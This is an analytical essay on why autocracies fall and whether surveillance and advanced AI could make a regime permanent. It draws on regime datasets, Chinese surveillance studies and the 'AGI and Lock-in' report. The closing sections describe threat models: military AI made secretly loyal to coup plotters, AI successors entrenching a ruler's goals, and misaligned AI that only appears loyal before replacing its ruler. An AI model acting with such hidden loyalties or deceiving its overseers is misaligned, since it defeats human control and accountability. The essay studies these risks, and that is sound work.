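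*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016. Coups were the most common ending here too. Endings through war between states came in waves, with peaks around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War. A count that begins in 1946 misses both peaks, and its low figure for such endings may partly reflect an unusually long period without war between great powers.

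The figure also depends on what counts as an ending. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime. Djuve and colleagues count two earlier endings there, one in 1941, when British and Soviet troops invaded, and one in 1953, when a coup backed by the American Central Intelligence Agency removed the prime minister. Their dataset therefore includes an ending by foreign force and a foreign-backed coup that the Geddes dataset does not.

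### Four totalitarian regimes

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. A group of German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but he survived, and his government kept control of the population until Allied troops occupied the country.

The Khmer Rouge also fell to an invasion. They had repeatedly attacked Vietnamese border villages, and in December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and took the capital within two weeks. Vietnam put a group of Cambodian defectors in charge and kept troops there until 1989. The new government was communist and far from free, but the mass killing stopped. Meanwhile, China armed the remaining Khmer Rouge fighters, and Thailand let them use its territory.

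The Soviet Union collapsed without a foreign invasion. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, cites economic decay, the elite's misjudgement of reform and the loss of international support as reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, expecting to strengthen the system. Hardliners tried to depose him in August 1991, but their coup failed within three days, and by the end of the year the republics had become independent. Competition with the United States added to the economic trouble, since the armed forces took perhaps 15% of Soviet output, but the inefficient planned economy would have struggled anyway.

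North Korea's regime has survived with much foreign help. Soviet occupation officials chose Kim Il Sung as its leader, and Chinese troops rescued it in 1950. During the famine of the 1990s, it received food from China and from its enemies, including South Korea and the United States.

Foreign armies therefore ended two of these four regimes, compared with 5% of the rulers in Svolik's table. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A totalitarian regime tries to destroy every independent group that might organise a revolt or a coup, and the more it succeeds, the more its subjects depend on outside help.

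### Influence without invasion

Other states influence a regime directly when they invade or remove its ruler in a raid. They also influence it indirectly, by changing what its people know and want or what its rulers are able to do. Counts of how autocracies ended usually list the indirect cases under another cause. In 1982, for example, Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain retook them within three months. The defeat discredited the generals, who allowed an election the following year and gave up power. The regime ended with an election, but it might have lasted much longer without the defeat.

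Several kinds of indirect influence combined in the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. In May Hungary began dismantling the fence on its border with Austria, and in September it let East Germans cross. Tens of thousands left for West Germany, which gave them citizenship automatically. Those who stayed began to march in growing numbers, and on 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall.

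The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the chance to leave usually weakens protest, because the most discontented people go first. This fits East Germany before 1961, when around three million people left and opposition at home was fairly weak. It also fits Cuba, where Fidel Castro sometimes let large numbers of critics leave. In a later article, Hirschman concluded that the departures from East Germany in 1989 had instead encouraged protest, because they showed everyone how weak the government had become.

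Seeing a richer and freer neighbour does not necessarily turn people against an autocracy. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. *Opium for the Masses* (Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference and found that access to the broadcasts made people more satisfied with the East German regime, probably because they watched mainly for entertainment. This suggests that people can compare their country with others for decades without endangering its government, though the Western example may still have mattered in 1989, when the same channels carried news of the protests.

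Exiles can organise from abroad, but this may not lead to freedom. Ruhollah Khomeini directed the opposition to the Shah from a village near Paris in the last months of 1978, and then founded another autocracy.

Refuge for *rulers* matters too. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist dictators, who concentrate power in their own hands, faced exile, prison or death after losing office. Rulers who fear this have little reason to negotiate, so they suggest that a foreign government that wants a dictator to leave should offer a safe place to go. In 1986, after mass protests and a military mutiny, the American air force flew Ferdinand Marcos out of the Philippines to Hawaii. The ruler of a world regime would have nowhere to go and therefore more reason to fight to the end.

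Economic pressure has a mixed record. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew loans to South Africa, and many governments imposed sanctions soon afterwards. The white government began negotiating an end to apartheid in 1990, but strikes and unrest at home had also made the country hard to govern, and the decline of Soviet power had made the opposition look less threatening. The American embargo on Cuba did not stop Fidel Castro and his brother Raúl from ruling for decades.

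Outside pressure can also affect how autocrats lose power. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz believe that changes in Western priorities after the Cold War almost certainly helped reduce the share of rulers who fell to coups. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when they wrote. Pressure against coups may not help people escape autocracy, because a foreign government that discourages coups against elected presidents may also discourage officers from removing a dictator.

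### When power shifts among the great powers

Regimes often fall around the same time. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1880 and the First World War only 1–5% of regimes broke down in any year. In 1848 about 20% did, and the figure was nearly as high just after each world war.

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden changes in the relative power of leading states explain many of these waves. His main examples are the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. A state that rises in such a shock can impose its own kind of government on weaker countries. It can also offer them trade, aid or protection, which strengthens its supporters there. Other governments may copy it because it looks successful.

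The direction of the wave depends on which states have gained power. Democracy spread after Germany and Austria-Hungary lost the First World War. During the Depression, Nazi Germany recovered faster than the democracies, and fascist ideas gained followers across Europe and in Latin America. Victory in 1945 helped both American democracy and Soviet communism. Gunitsky also explains that many gains don't last because countries that change course in response to events abroad often lack the domestic support a new system needs. When the outside pressure weakens, some change back.

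Great-power shifts cannot explain every wave. The revolutions of 1848 spread from country to country without a comparable shift in international power. The events of 1989 fit the theory better, because Soviet power had held several of the regimes in place. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were in East Germany that autumn, and Gorbachev kept them in their barracks.

Even then, the same shock had very different results from country to country. According to Geddes and colleagues, five of the 16 communist countries that existed in 1988 soon ceased to exist, and Afghanistan fell to warlords. Of the remaining ten, five became democracies and five kept their old regimes. China's rulers sent their army against protesters in Beijing in June 1989, on the same day that Poles voted in a partly free election. China's rulers had made their own revolution and commanded their own troops, so Moscow's reluctance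 to use force did not weaken them.

The international setting also seems to affect what replaces an autocracy. Over the whole period from 1946, dominant-party regimes, in which one party controls policy and the choice of leaders, gave way to another autocracy more often than to democracy. After 1990, about two thirds of those that fell gave way to democracy. Economic growth and other changes may explain part of this change. But rich democracies were then the strongest countries in the world, and they offered new democracies aid, trade and, in much of Eastern Europe, eventual European Union membership.

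An autocratic takeover of the leading state would be the kind of shock Gunitsky describes. If the United States became an autocracy, pro-democracy movements would lose a powerful supporter, and would-be autocrats elsewhere would have a successful model to copy. Many countries might then become less free without being invaded.

### Caplan's dilemma

Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2005 that totalitarian regimes with free neighbours face a dilemma. A regime can last only if its leaders keep passing power to people who believe in the system. But it also has to keep up with its rivals, which means learning about their science, industry and weapons. The people who do this will include future leaders, and what they see abroad may weaken their belief.

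A regime can protect its heirs from this by closing the country, but it will then probably fall behind and become easier to defeat. A regime with no rivals could close itself off at much less risk, because nobody could take advantage if its economy stagnated.

The Soviet Union is the best example. Alexander Yakovlev, who became one of the main architects of Gorbachev's reforms, spent a year at Columbia University in New York and a decade as ambassador to Canada. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and visited Canada in 1983, where he and Yakovlev talked at length about what was wrong with their country. Both could compare Soviet shops and farms with foreign ones.

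Exposure doesn't always have this effect. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London, yet both ruled brutally. Both inherited power from their fathers and would have risked their lives by giving it up, so they had reason to keep the system they inherited even if they saw that another was better for most people.

China has also found a partial way around the dilemma. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping sent students abroad, let in foreign companies and copied much foreign technology. The Communist Party gave up much of its control over daily life but kept its monopoly on power. Exposure to rivals may therefore make a totalitarian regime milder without making it democratic. A nuclear-armed regime can also survive falling further behind than one that has to fear invasion, which may partly explain how North Korea has stayed so closed.

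A regime without rivals could still lose its believers for domestic reasons. Soviet terror probably eased after Stalin's death partly because his successors had all feared becoming its next victims, a fear that didn't depend on knowing about other countries.

Caplan's argument is therefore best read as a claim about one source of change among several. Without free countries, future leaders would have less reason to doubt the system, and any who wanted to change it would have no working alternative to study. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan saw a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. This is an informed guess that cannot be tested against the historical record.

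### Outside powers that keep autocracies alive

Other states have also prevented many autocracies from ending. In Hungary in 1956, a popular revolt brought in a government that promised free elections and withdrawal from the Soviet alliance. Soviet forces crushed the revolt in November, killing some 2,500 Hungarians, and about 200,000 people fled the country. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the change began inside the ruling party, whose new leader, Alexander Dubček, ended most censorship. The Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded in August. Dubček lost his post the next year, and communist rule lasted another two decades.

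One was a revolt and the other a reform by insiders, which are two of the usual routes out of autocracy. Both had made real progress before a foreign army intervened. Without the Soviet Union, both countries might have become free much earlier. A list of regime endings leaves out both cases because the regimes survived.

The United States supported autocracies too, especially anticommunist ones. Geddes and colleagues attribute much of the rise of military regimes during the Cold War to American and Soviet strategic support, and much of the later decline in military and dominant-party regimes to the withdrawal of that support.

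Foreign support explains much of why Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria did not fall in 2015, when he seemed to be losing the civil war. Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah helped him survive. When rebels attacked again in November 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Assad's army disintegrated, and within two weeks the rebels had ended his regime and he had fled to Moscow.

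Removing all outside states would therefore remove the protectors of autocracy as well as its opponents. This would help rebels little if the world regime had its own forces everywhere. People who rebelled in one province would face troops from the others, much as Hungarians faced Soviet troops, and could not hope that the central government would one day lose interest in them. Rebels would have a better chance if the regime ruled through a veto and left local governments to police their own people, because it might not rescue a local autocrat as long as the new government obeyed.

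### Regime change imposed from abroad

Removing a ruler is often easier than changing how a country is governed. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes examined two centuries of foreign-imposed regime change. He found that it makes civil war more likely, that the new leaders are more likely to lose power violently, and that it does not reliably improve relations between the intervening country and the target.

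Downes gives two main reasons. An invasion may break up the defeated army and leave thousands of armed men with no job and a grievance, as happened in Iraq in 2003. The new leader also faces conflicting demands from the foreign government and people at home. If he does what the foreign government wants, people at home may rebel, and if he does what they want, the foreign government may turn on him.

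In an earlier article, *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Downes and Jonathan Monten found that imposed regime change usually doesn't bring democracy, particularly when the foreign power only replaces the leader. Democracy is more likely when the foreign power also builds democratic institutions in a country that is fairly rich, is not deeply divided by ethnicity, and has some experience of representative government. West Germany after 1945 met these conditions much better than Afghanistan did in 2001. However, foreign powers tend to intervene in countries that are already troubled, some of which would have had civil wars anyway.

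In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro stayed in office after the July 2024 election, although voting records collected by the opposition showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won easily. Nearly eight million Venezuelans had already left the country, but this had not brought Maduro down. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked military sites around Caracas, captured him and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Cuba, which had supplied some of his bodyguards, said that 32 of its officers died. Russia and China, his other main supporters, condemned the raid but did not fight for him.

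The raid removed Maduro and left most of his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president two days later with the support of the army and the courts. President Trump said the United States would run the country for a time, but he chose to work with Rodríguez rather than with the opposition. In the following weeks her government released several hundred political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to foreign companies, while the United States took control of Venezuelan oil sales. Rodríguez's government did not hold an immediate election.

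By the criteria of Geddes and colleagues, this was a change of leader within the same regime. The regime would end if an opponent won a competitive election and took office, or if the ruling group fundamentally changed the rules about who can govern. The raid shows that a much stronger state can remove a ruler within hours. It also shows the limits of direct influence, because the foreign government had its own aims and found it convenient to deal with the people already in charge.

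### What would be lost without other states

The small share of endings caused by foreign force could understate how much other states matter. Suppose that a regime has the same chance of falling every year, and that half of all regimes fall within 14 years, as in the data of Geddes and colleagues. If foreign force causes 5% of endings, removing it would raise the median lifetime only to just under 15 years. But if half of the other endings also depended on indirect influence from abroad, removing all outside influence would raise the median to about 29 years.

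The second assumption is invented, and nobody has measured the true share. A measurement would have to include cases like Argentina and East Germany and subtract cases like Hungary, where outside influence prevented an ending. But the example shows why the 5% is not enough to determine how much outside states matter.

The same calculation suggests that the absence of other states would not be enough to make a regime permanent. A regime with a median lifetime of 29 years has less than a one in ten billion chance of lasting a thousand years. Monarchies in the data were more durable, with about a 2% chance of ending each year, compared with 13% for military regimes. But even if the absence of other states halved the figure for monarchies to 1%, their chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about one in 23,000. To become permanent, a world regime would also have to prevent almost every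 coup, revolt and failed succession.

But the end of one world regime might not bring freedom. Most autocracies in the data gave way to another autocracy, even with democracies elsewhere to copy, trade with and ask for help. After a coup against a world dictator, the new rulers would have no democratic neighbours to press them for elections. The world could pass through many short-lived regimes and remain an autocracy for centuries.

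## Whether surveillance and AI tools have made autocracies last longer

Researchers have found that camera networks, facial recognition and automated censorship moderately reduce protest. There is much less evidence that these tools have saved autocracies that would otherwise have fallen.

The latest global count doesn't show whether surveillance and AI tools have made autocracies last longer, because the number of autocracies also rises when democracies fail. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and WEXFO (2026), a forum on free expression, puts the share of people living under autocracy at 74%. By V-Dem's measure, the average person had about as much democracy in 1978 as now, even though autocrats then had no internet or facial recognition.

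### Do regimes with more digital repression survive longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) provides the main cross-country evidence. It scores each dictatorship from 2000 to 2017 using expert ratings of six government practices, such as monitoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet.

The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and almost 25 years after that. Democracy Digest quotes the same three analysts, who present this as a sign that autocracies have become more durable by adopting new technologies. But military regimes, which have about a 13% chance of ending each year, fell from 38% of autocracies during the Cold War to under 10%. If every other kind of autocracy had a 4% chance throughout (an invented figure), the average chance of ending would have dropped from 7.4% a year to 4.9%,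 even if no regime had become more durable.

Frantz and her colleagues therefore adjusted for the type of regime, national income and the government's technical capacity. They found that a regime scoring one unit higher on digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation (a common measure of how much scores vary), was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year. This would be a large effect, since the average annual risk was 3.8%. If the risk stayed at 3.8%, half of all regimes would fall within 18 years. At 2.5%, this would take 27 years.

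However, the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. It also comes from comparing different regimes, and regimes that were already secure may use more digital repression. North Korea has the highest digital repression score in the data, but the Kim family had ruled for half a century before the study period began. Within the same regimes over time, increases in digital repression had almost no effect on the risk of collapse.

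The second test has weaknesses too. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Governments may also increase digital repression when they are in trouble, which would make the tools look less useful than they are.

Some regimes have fallen despite heavy digital repression. Tunisia's government had a higher average digital repression score than China's, but protesters brought it down in 2011. Sudan and Bangladesh also ranked near the top. Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of protest, and Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024, a few weeks after her government had shut down the internet.

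The evidence on protest is stronger. Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime's digital repression score rose by one unit, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by four to six percentage points. In an average year the chance was 58%, so most digitally repressive regimes still faced protests. Torture and political killings also tended to rise with digital repression. The researchers think better information helps the police choose whom to attack, so the new tools add to violence instead of replacing it.

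### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The evidence from China is more detailed because its local governments bought surveillance technology at different times. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts, with almost three million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between police or other security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. One contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

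When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

These purchases make it hard to tell whether the technology works. If police buy facial recognition where people protest, the places with the most of it will tend to have the most protests, even if it prevents some. Beraja and his co-authors avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects protests but can't be controlled by the police.

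The researchers started with 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility. A statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. They then compared how much the same favourable weather increased unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

The effect of favourable weather on protests was a quarter smaller where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect was about half as large as usual. For example, if good protest weather normally led to four extra incidents, it would lead to three in a prefecture with more AI and two in one that also had many cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

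Although the weather varies by chance, police purchases of AI don't, so other differences between prefectures may explain the result. This is less likely because neither facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies nor a history of unrest reduced the effect of the weather. The main estimate is still fairly uncertain, and in the simplest version it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

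The study measures local unrest, most of which was unlikely to threaten the Communist Party. The average prefecture had fewer than one reported protest per quarter. The Party held power throughout, so the data can't show whether facial recognition changed its chance of survival. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

"AI-tocracy" argues that AI surveillance and the regime that buys it strengthen each other. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance may therefore end up with a stronger AI industry, which can then sell it better surveillance.

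### More arrests and less welfare

Autocrats also stay in power by giving people things they want. The political scientist Xu Xu argues that they do this partly because they can't tell determined opponents from people with ordinary complaints, so they have to keep large numbers of people fairly content, for instance with pensions and hospitals. Surveillance can identify the determined opponents, and arresting them costs less than keeping so many people content.

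*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police list buys a train ticket to take a complaint to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the trip.

About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, before the rest of the country. Spending on police and courts then grew faster in their counties than elsewhere. Xu estimated the effect at between 3.6% and 11.6%, using two methods that should give its lower and upper limits. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the same counties, but education spending did not clearly change.

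The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. These counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others did. The average was only 0.13, so this almost doubled the number. The pilot counties also had fewer hospital beds and less grain than the comparison suggested they would have had without the cameras. The numbers of pupils and welfare centres did not change, so police repression replaced only some of the benefits.

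By 2017 pilot counties were making no more political arrests than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to them. The regime would be safer if the police had arrested nearly everyone willing to organise a protest, but it might be no safer than before if its opponents had learned to hide.

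Surveillance has so far met fairly little resistance in China. In a later talk, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance discourages political participation and can spread quickly because people hardly notice it. More intrusive methods may be more likely to provoke a backlash. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) surveyed over 2,000 people about four forms of digital control, including ordinary street cameras. They argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether they realise the state intends to control them.

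The effect on behaviour may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people follow everyday rules more carefully when cameras are new, but become less careful as they get used to the cameras and learn how often the state actually punishes anyone.

### Why mass protest now fails more often

The success rate of protest movements has fallen sharply while digital surveillance has spread. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence, 325 of them mainly nonviolent. Wilmot (2021), who trains activists, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has dropped from 52% to 34%. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the nonviolent rate at slightly below 34% since 2010, and the violent rate at 8%.

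The Harvard Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads, gives a bleaker figure: since 2010, about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed. The figures may differ because many campaigns in the larger count sought independence or a new leader rather than democracy.

The decline may have happened because governments became better at preventing or exhausting protests, and surveillance could be part of this. Chenoweth mentions "savvier state responses" but puts more weight on weaknesses in the movements, including poor planning and too little work on building coalitions. Recent campaigns have also attracted fewer participants. More violent repression does not seem to explain the decline, because Chenoweth found that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less common (Waging Nonviolence, 2017).

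Technology could have contributed to these weaknesses even without helping the police. A movement that needed months to work through churches and trade unions to organise its first march would have had a network to fall back on when the government refused to give in. Social media can now bring a crowd together in days, but the crowd may have no leaders who can negotiate and no plan for the following month.

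Easier organising could also lower the success rate by encouraging groups with little support to try. If the success rate drops from 52% to 34% but the number of campaigns rises by about half, about as many campaigns succeed as before. The number of nonviolent campaigns has grown, so the falling rate doesn't by itself mean that autocrats are safer.

Opponents also benefit from the technology directly. Social media helped protesters bring down the long-ruling dictators of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen in 2011 and 2012. Governments have since adapted, and their opponents will presumably adapt again. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) recommends studying the two sides together, because each acts on what it expects the other to do. A ruler who expects a well-organised opposition will spend more on surveillance, so heavy spending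 may reflect a threat to the ruler as well as the ruler's strength.

### What frightened people don't reveal

Repression also weakens automated surveillance. An AI system learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment hide what they think, so the system has less to learn from as repression increases. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

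Yang tested the idea on censorship in China, using ten million posts from the social media site Weibo and a Chinese company's own model for rating posts' political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). This could matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying things that were rare in the data the system was trained on.

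In a later article, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will not fix the problem, since extra data from frightened people has the same gaps. But Yang points out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that information from democracies, where people speak more freely, is useful for training repressive AI. A world regime would have no democracies to draw on, although it could keep what people had written before it took power.

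Yang and Xu seem to disagree, since Xu thinks surveillance solves the dictator's information problem. Much of the difference comes from the kind of data involved. People can avoid criticising the government online, but they can't easily take a train without showing identification or walk through a city without showing their faces. Fear therefore harms systems that judge opinions more than it harms those that track movements. Tracking also has limits, because the police have to know whom to follow. Xu accepts that more repression could eventually make people hide their views better, and suggests that this gives governments a reason to conceal the repression.

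Even with good data, a government has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Suppose a city of a million people contains 1,000 who would organise a protest. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will identify 900 organisers, along with almost 10,000 people who would not organise one. If the police make the system more sensitive, so that it detects 95% of organisers but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will identify 50 more organisers and wrongly flag about 40,000 more people.

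*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers can't escape this trade-off. Arresting too many innocent people angers the public, while arresting too few suspects leaves real opponents free. Governments may therefore swing between strict control and sudden relaxation, as China has done, according to the article. The argument seems right for a government that worries about public anger, but a very brutal one might accept the 40,000 mistakes.

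These limits may already be changing, because most of the measurements predate the recent advances in AI. The cross-country data end in 2017, and the Chinese data on unrest end in 2020. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes powerful AI systems that now support censorship by government bodies and private companies. Newer systems can probably recognize jokes and indirect criticism that older ones missed, which might help censors learn some of what people hide out of fear. No comparable study has yet measured the effect of these systems on protest or regime survival.

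### Coups and succession

Preventing protest would extend the life of many autocracies but would not make them permanent. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and elections brought down about as many. If surveillance had prevented all of these protest and election defeats and left the other risks unchanged, the average chance of collapse would have fallen from 3.8% a year to about 2%, roughly the rate for monarchies. At that rate, half of all regimes would still have fallen within about 33 years.

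The decline in coups does more to explain why autocracies have recently lasted longer. A rough calculation from Frantz and colleagues' figures suggests that coups ended a little more than one dictatorship a year between 1946 and 2000, but only about one every five years between 2001 and 2017. Protests ended about one every two years in both periods, so most of the decline in regime endings came from the decline in coups. The end of the Cold War probably had a lot to do with coups becoming rarer.

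Surveillance may have helped to prevent some coups. A ruler can read generals' messages as well as students', and China's government often leaves online complaints about local corruption uncensored to monitor its officials. Xu also suggests that rulers who prevent protests need the army less, which could make a military takeover less likely, but he leaves this for future research. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, note that studies of digital repression have mostly looked at ordinary citizens, even though insiders remove most autocrats.

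Watching insiders is also harder than watching the public, because some of them run the surveillance. In Gabon, where the Bongo family had ruled since 1967, the government cut off the internet on the evening of the August 2023 election. Four days later, officers led by the head of the president's own guard overthrew him. The shutdown may have made protests harder to organise, but it did not stop the soldiers, who already had barracks, radios and a chain of command.

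Surveillance also doesn't determine who succeeds a ruler or whether that person continues the same policies. Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan for 27 years with the help of a feared security service. After he died in 2016, his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over, dismissed the service's long-serving chief and released some political prisoners. Uzbekistan remained an autocracy, but its new ruler used the surveillance system differently.

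## Whether advanced AI could make a regime permanent

Karimov built up a feared security service, but he couldn't control what Mirziyoyev would do with it. An AI system that kept pursuing a ruler's aims after his death might remove this weakness. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such a system is possible. Forethought dates the report to October 2022, and 80,000 Hours calls it the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could use AI to entrench long-term control.

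Finnveden and his co-authors argue that once AGI exists, an institution could preserve a detailed account of almost any set of goals without loss. AI systems could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The claim is only that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. The same methods would work for a dictator's goals, a democratic constitution or a religion.

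### How an institution could keep its goals

Past institutions have kept their goals in documents and in people's heads. The people die, and their replacements interpret the documents differently. An institution run by AI could avoid this in several steps.

The institution would first record its founders' goals in much more detail than a constitution does. The record could be an AI system that had learned the founders' values or, if technology allowed, a working computer model of a founder's brain. When a new question came up, the institution could consult this record instead of guessing what the founders would have wanted.

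The institution would then store many copies in different places and compare them regularly. Suppose that each binary digit in a copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year, which is far worse than real computer storage. With three copies, a majority vote gives the wrong digit only if at least two copies are wrong, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. With nine copies, at least five must be wrong, and the chance falls to about one in 80 million. The institution would repair the damaged copies after each comparison, so errors wouldn't build up. 80,000 Hours adds that the AI could move its code to new hardware whenever the old hardware began to wear out.

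The systems that do the daily work are harder to protect because they have to learn, and learning may change their goals. The institution could regularly replace them with copies of a saved original, or have the original examine them for signs of change. It could also have several systems with different training review each important decision, so that a flaw in one would be less likely to go unnoticed.

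Human inspectors grow old, and some take bribes or join conspiracies. An AI inspector a thousand years from now could be an exact copy of the first one, and if it shared the institution's goals, it would gain nothing by plotting against the institution.

The calculated reliability of keeping many copies assumes that the copies fail independently. Every copy will contain any mistake in the original, and someone who can alter most of the copies at once will control the result of any majority vote among them. Error correction therefore protects very well against random damage but hardly at all against bad design or treachery, which are the more likely ways for a regime to fail.

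### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A regime that wanted to do without human workers would also need robots for the physical work, including repairing the computers. Its engineers would have to know how to give an AI system a goal and check that it really had that goal. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for systems much more capable than people.

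Above all, the argument assumes that no outside power is stronger. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have enabled it to defend itself. Otherwise, a foreign army could destroy the computers, or seize them and change the goals.

The report therefore starts from a position that a group that had taken over one state would still have to reach. It would first have to deal with nuclear rivals, hostile coalitions and countries copying its technology, and the report gives no reason to think the group would succeed. Powers that set up an institution by agreement might also insist on a way to amend its goals, which a dictator could leave out.

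### Removing the internal causes of failure

Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was inherent or accidental. If it was accidental, later rulers might learn how to make their regimes last much longer. Apart from defeat by foreign powers, regimes have fallen through revolts, splits among insiders and failed successions, and some have changed from within because their leaders stopped believing in them. Different technologies would affect each of these causes.

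Revolts are probably the easiest threat for a regime with advanced AI to prevent. Today's surveillance has only moderately reduced protest, but a regime with robot soldiers and workers could survive even if nearly everyone hated it. 80,000 Hours also mentions advanced lie detection, which could expose organisers whom cameras miss. But a regime that still needed human technicians to run its power stations would remain vulnerable to a strike by a few thousand people.

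Splits among insiders are more dangerous, since coups removed about two thirds of the rulers in Milan Svolik's count. If a dictator replaced his generals and ministers with loyal AI, the danger would come instead from the people who build and maintain it. Davidson told AXRP that plotters might need only about 10% of a country's military AI to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He was discussing coups against democracies, but an engineer could use the same method against a dictator.

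Davidson also suggested protecting democracies by having two companies build separate AI systems, one to control a military robot and the other able to shut it down. A dictator could adopt the same defence, and a plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. The ruler would probably be in most danger while people were still designing the AI, because few humans could interfere once loyal AI systems had taken over the design work.

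The simplest solution to the problem of succession would be a ruler who doesn't die. Several rulers have hoped for this, and 80,000 Hours repeats some examples from *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous. Kim Il Sung spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

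Even with a complete cure for ageing, a ruler could die from an accident, an infection or murder. If his chance of dying stayed at 0.05% a year, roughly the rate for young adults in the healthiest countries, he would have about a 61% chance of living another thousand years but less than a 1% chance of living ten thousand.

The other answer is to leave an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks, with orders to keep pursuing the ruler's aims after his death. The regime would then need no human heir, which would remove the danger in Caplan's dilemma that a successor's faith could weaken through contact with freer countries. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem.

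Gradual change in values is the hardest threat for a regime to remove while people hold any power at the top. An official may privately stop believing in the system and show it only after promotion, as Gorbachev did. Storing an AI's goals would prevent its values from changing in this way, and if the AI could govern without other people, their beliefs would matter little. A regime might also try to change the people. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan's list of things that could stabilise totalitarianism includes behavioural engineering, surveillance, longer-lived leaders and a single world government.

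These technologies depend on one another. A loyal AI successor is little use if an engineer can corrupt it, and an immortal ruler can still lose a civil war. The most stable regime would combine them in a system that needed no human cooperation, and no existing technology comes close to that.

### The ruler may lose control

A ruler who depends entirely on AI would be in great danger if the AI only appeared to be loyal. Davidson thinks that if nobody has solved alignment, misaligned systems would eventually replace the ruler they had helped into power.

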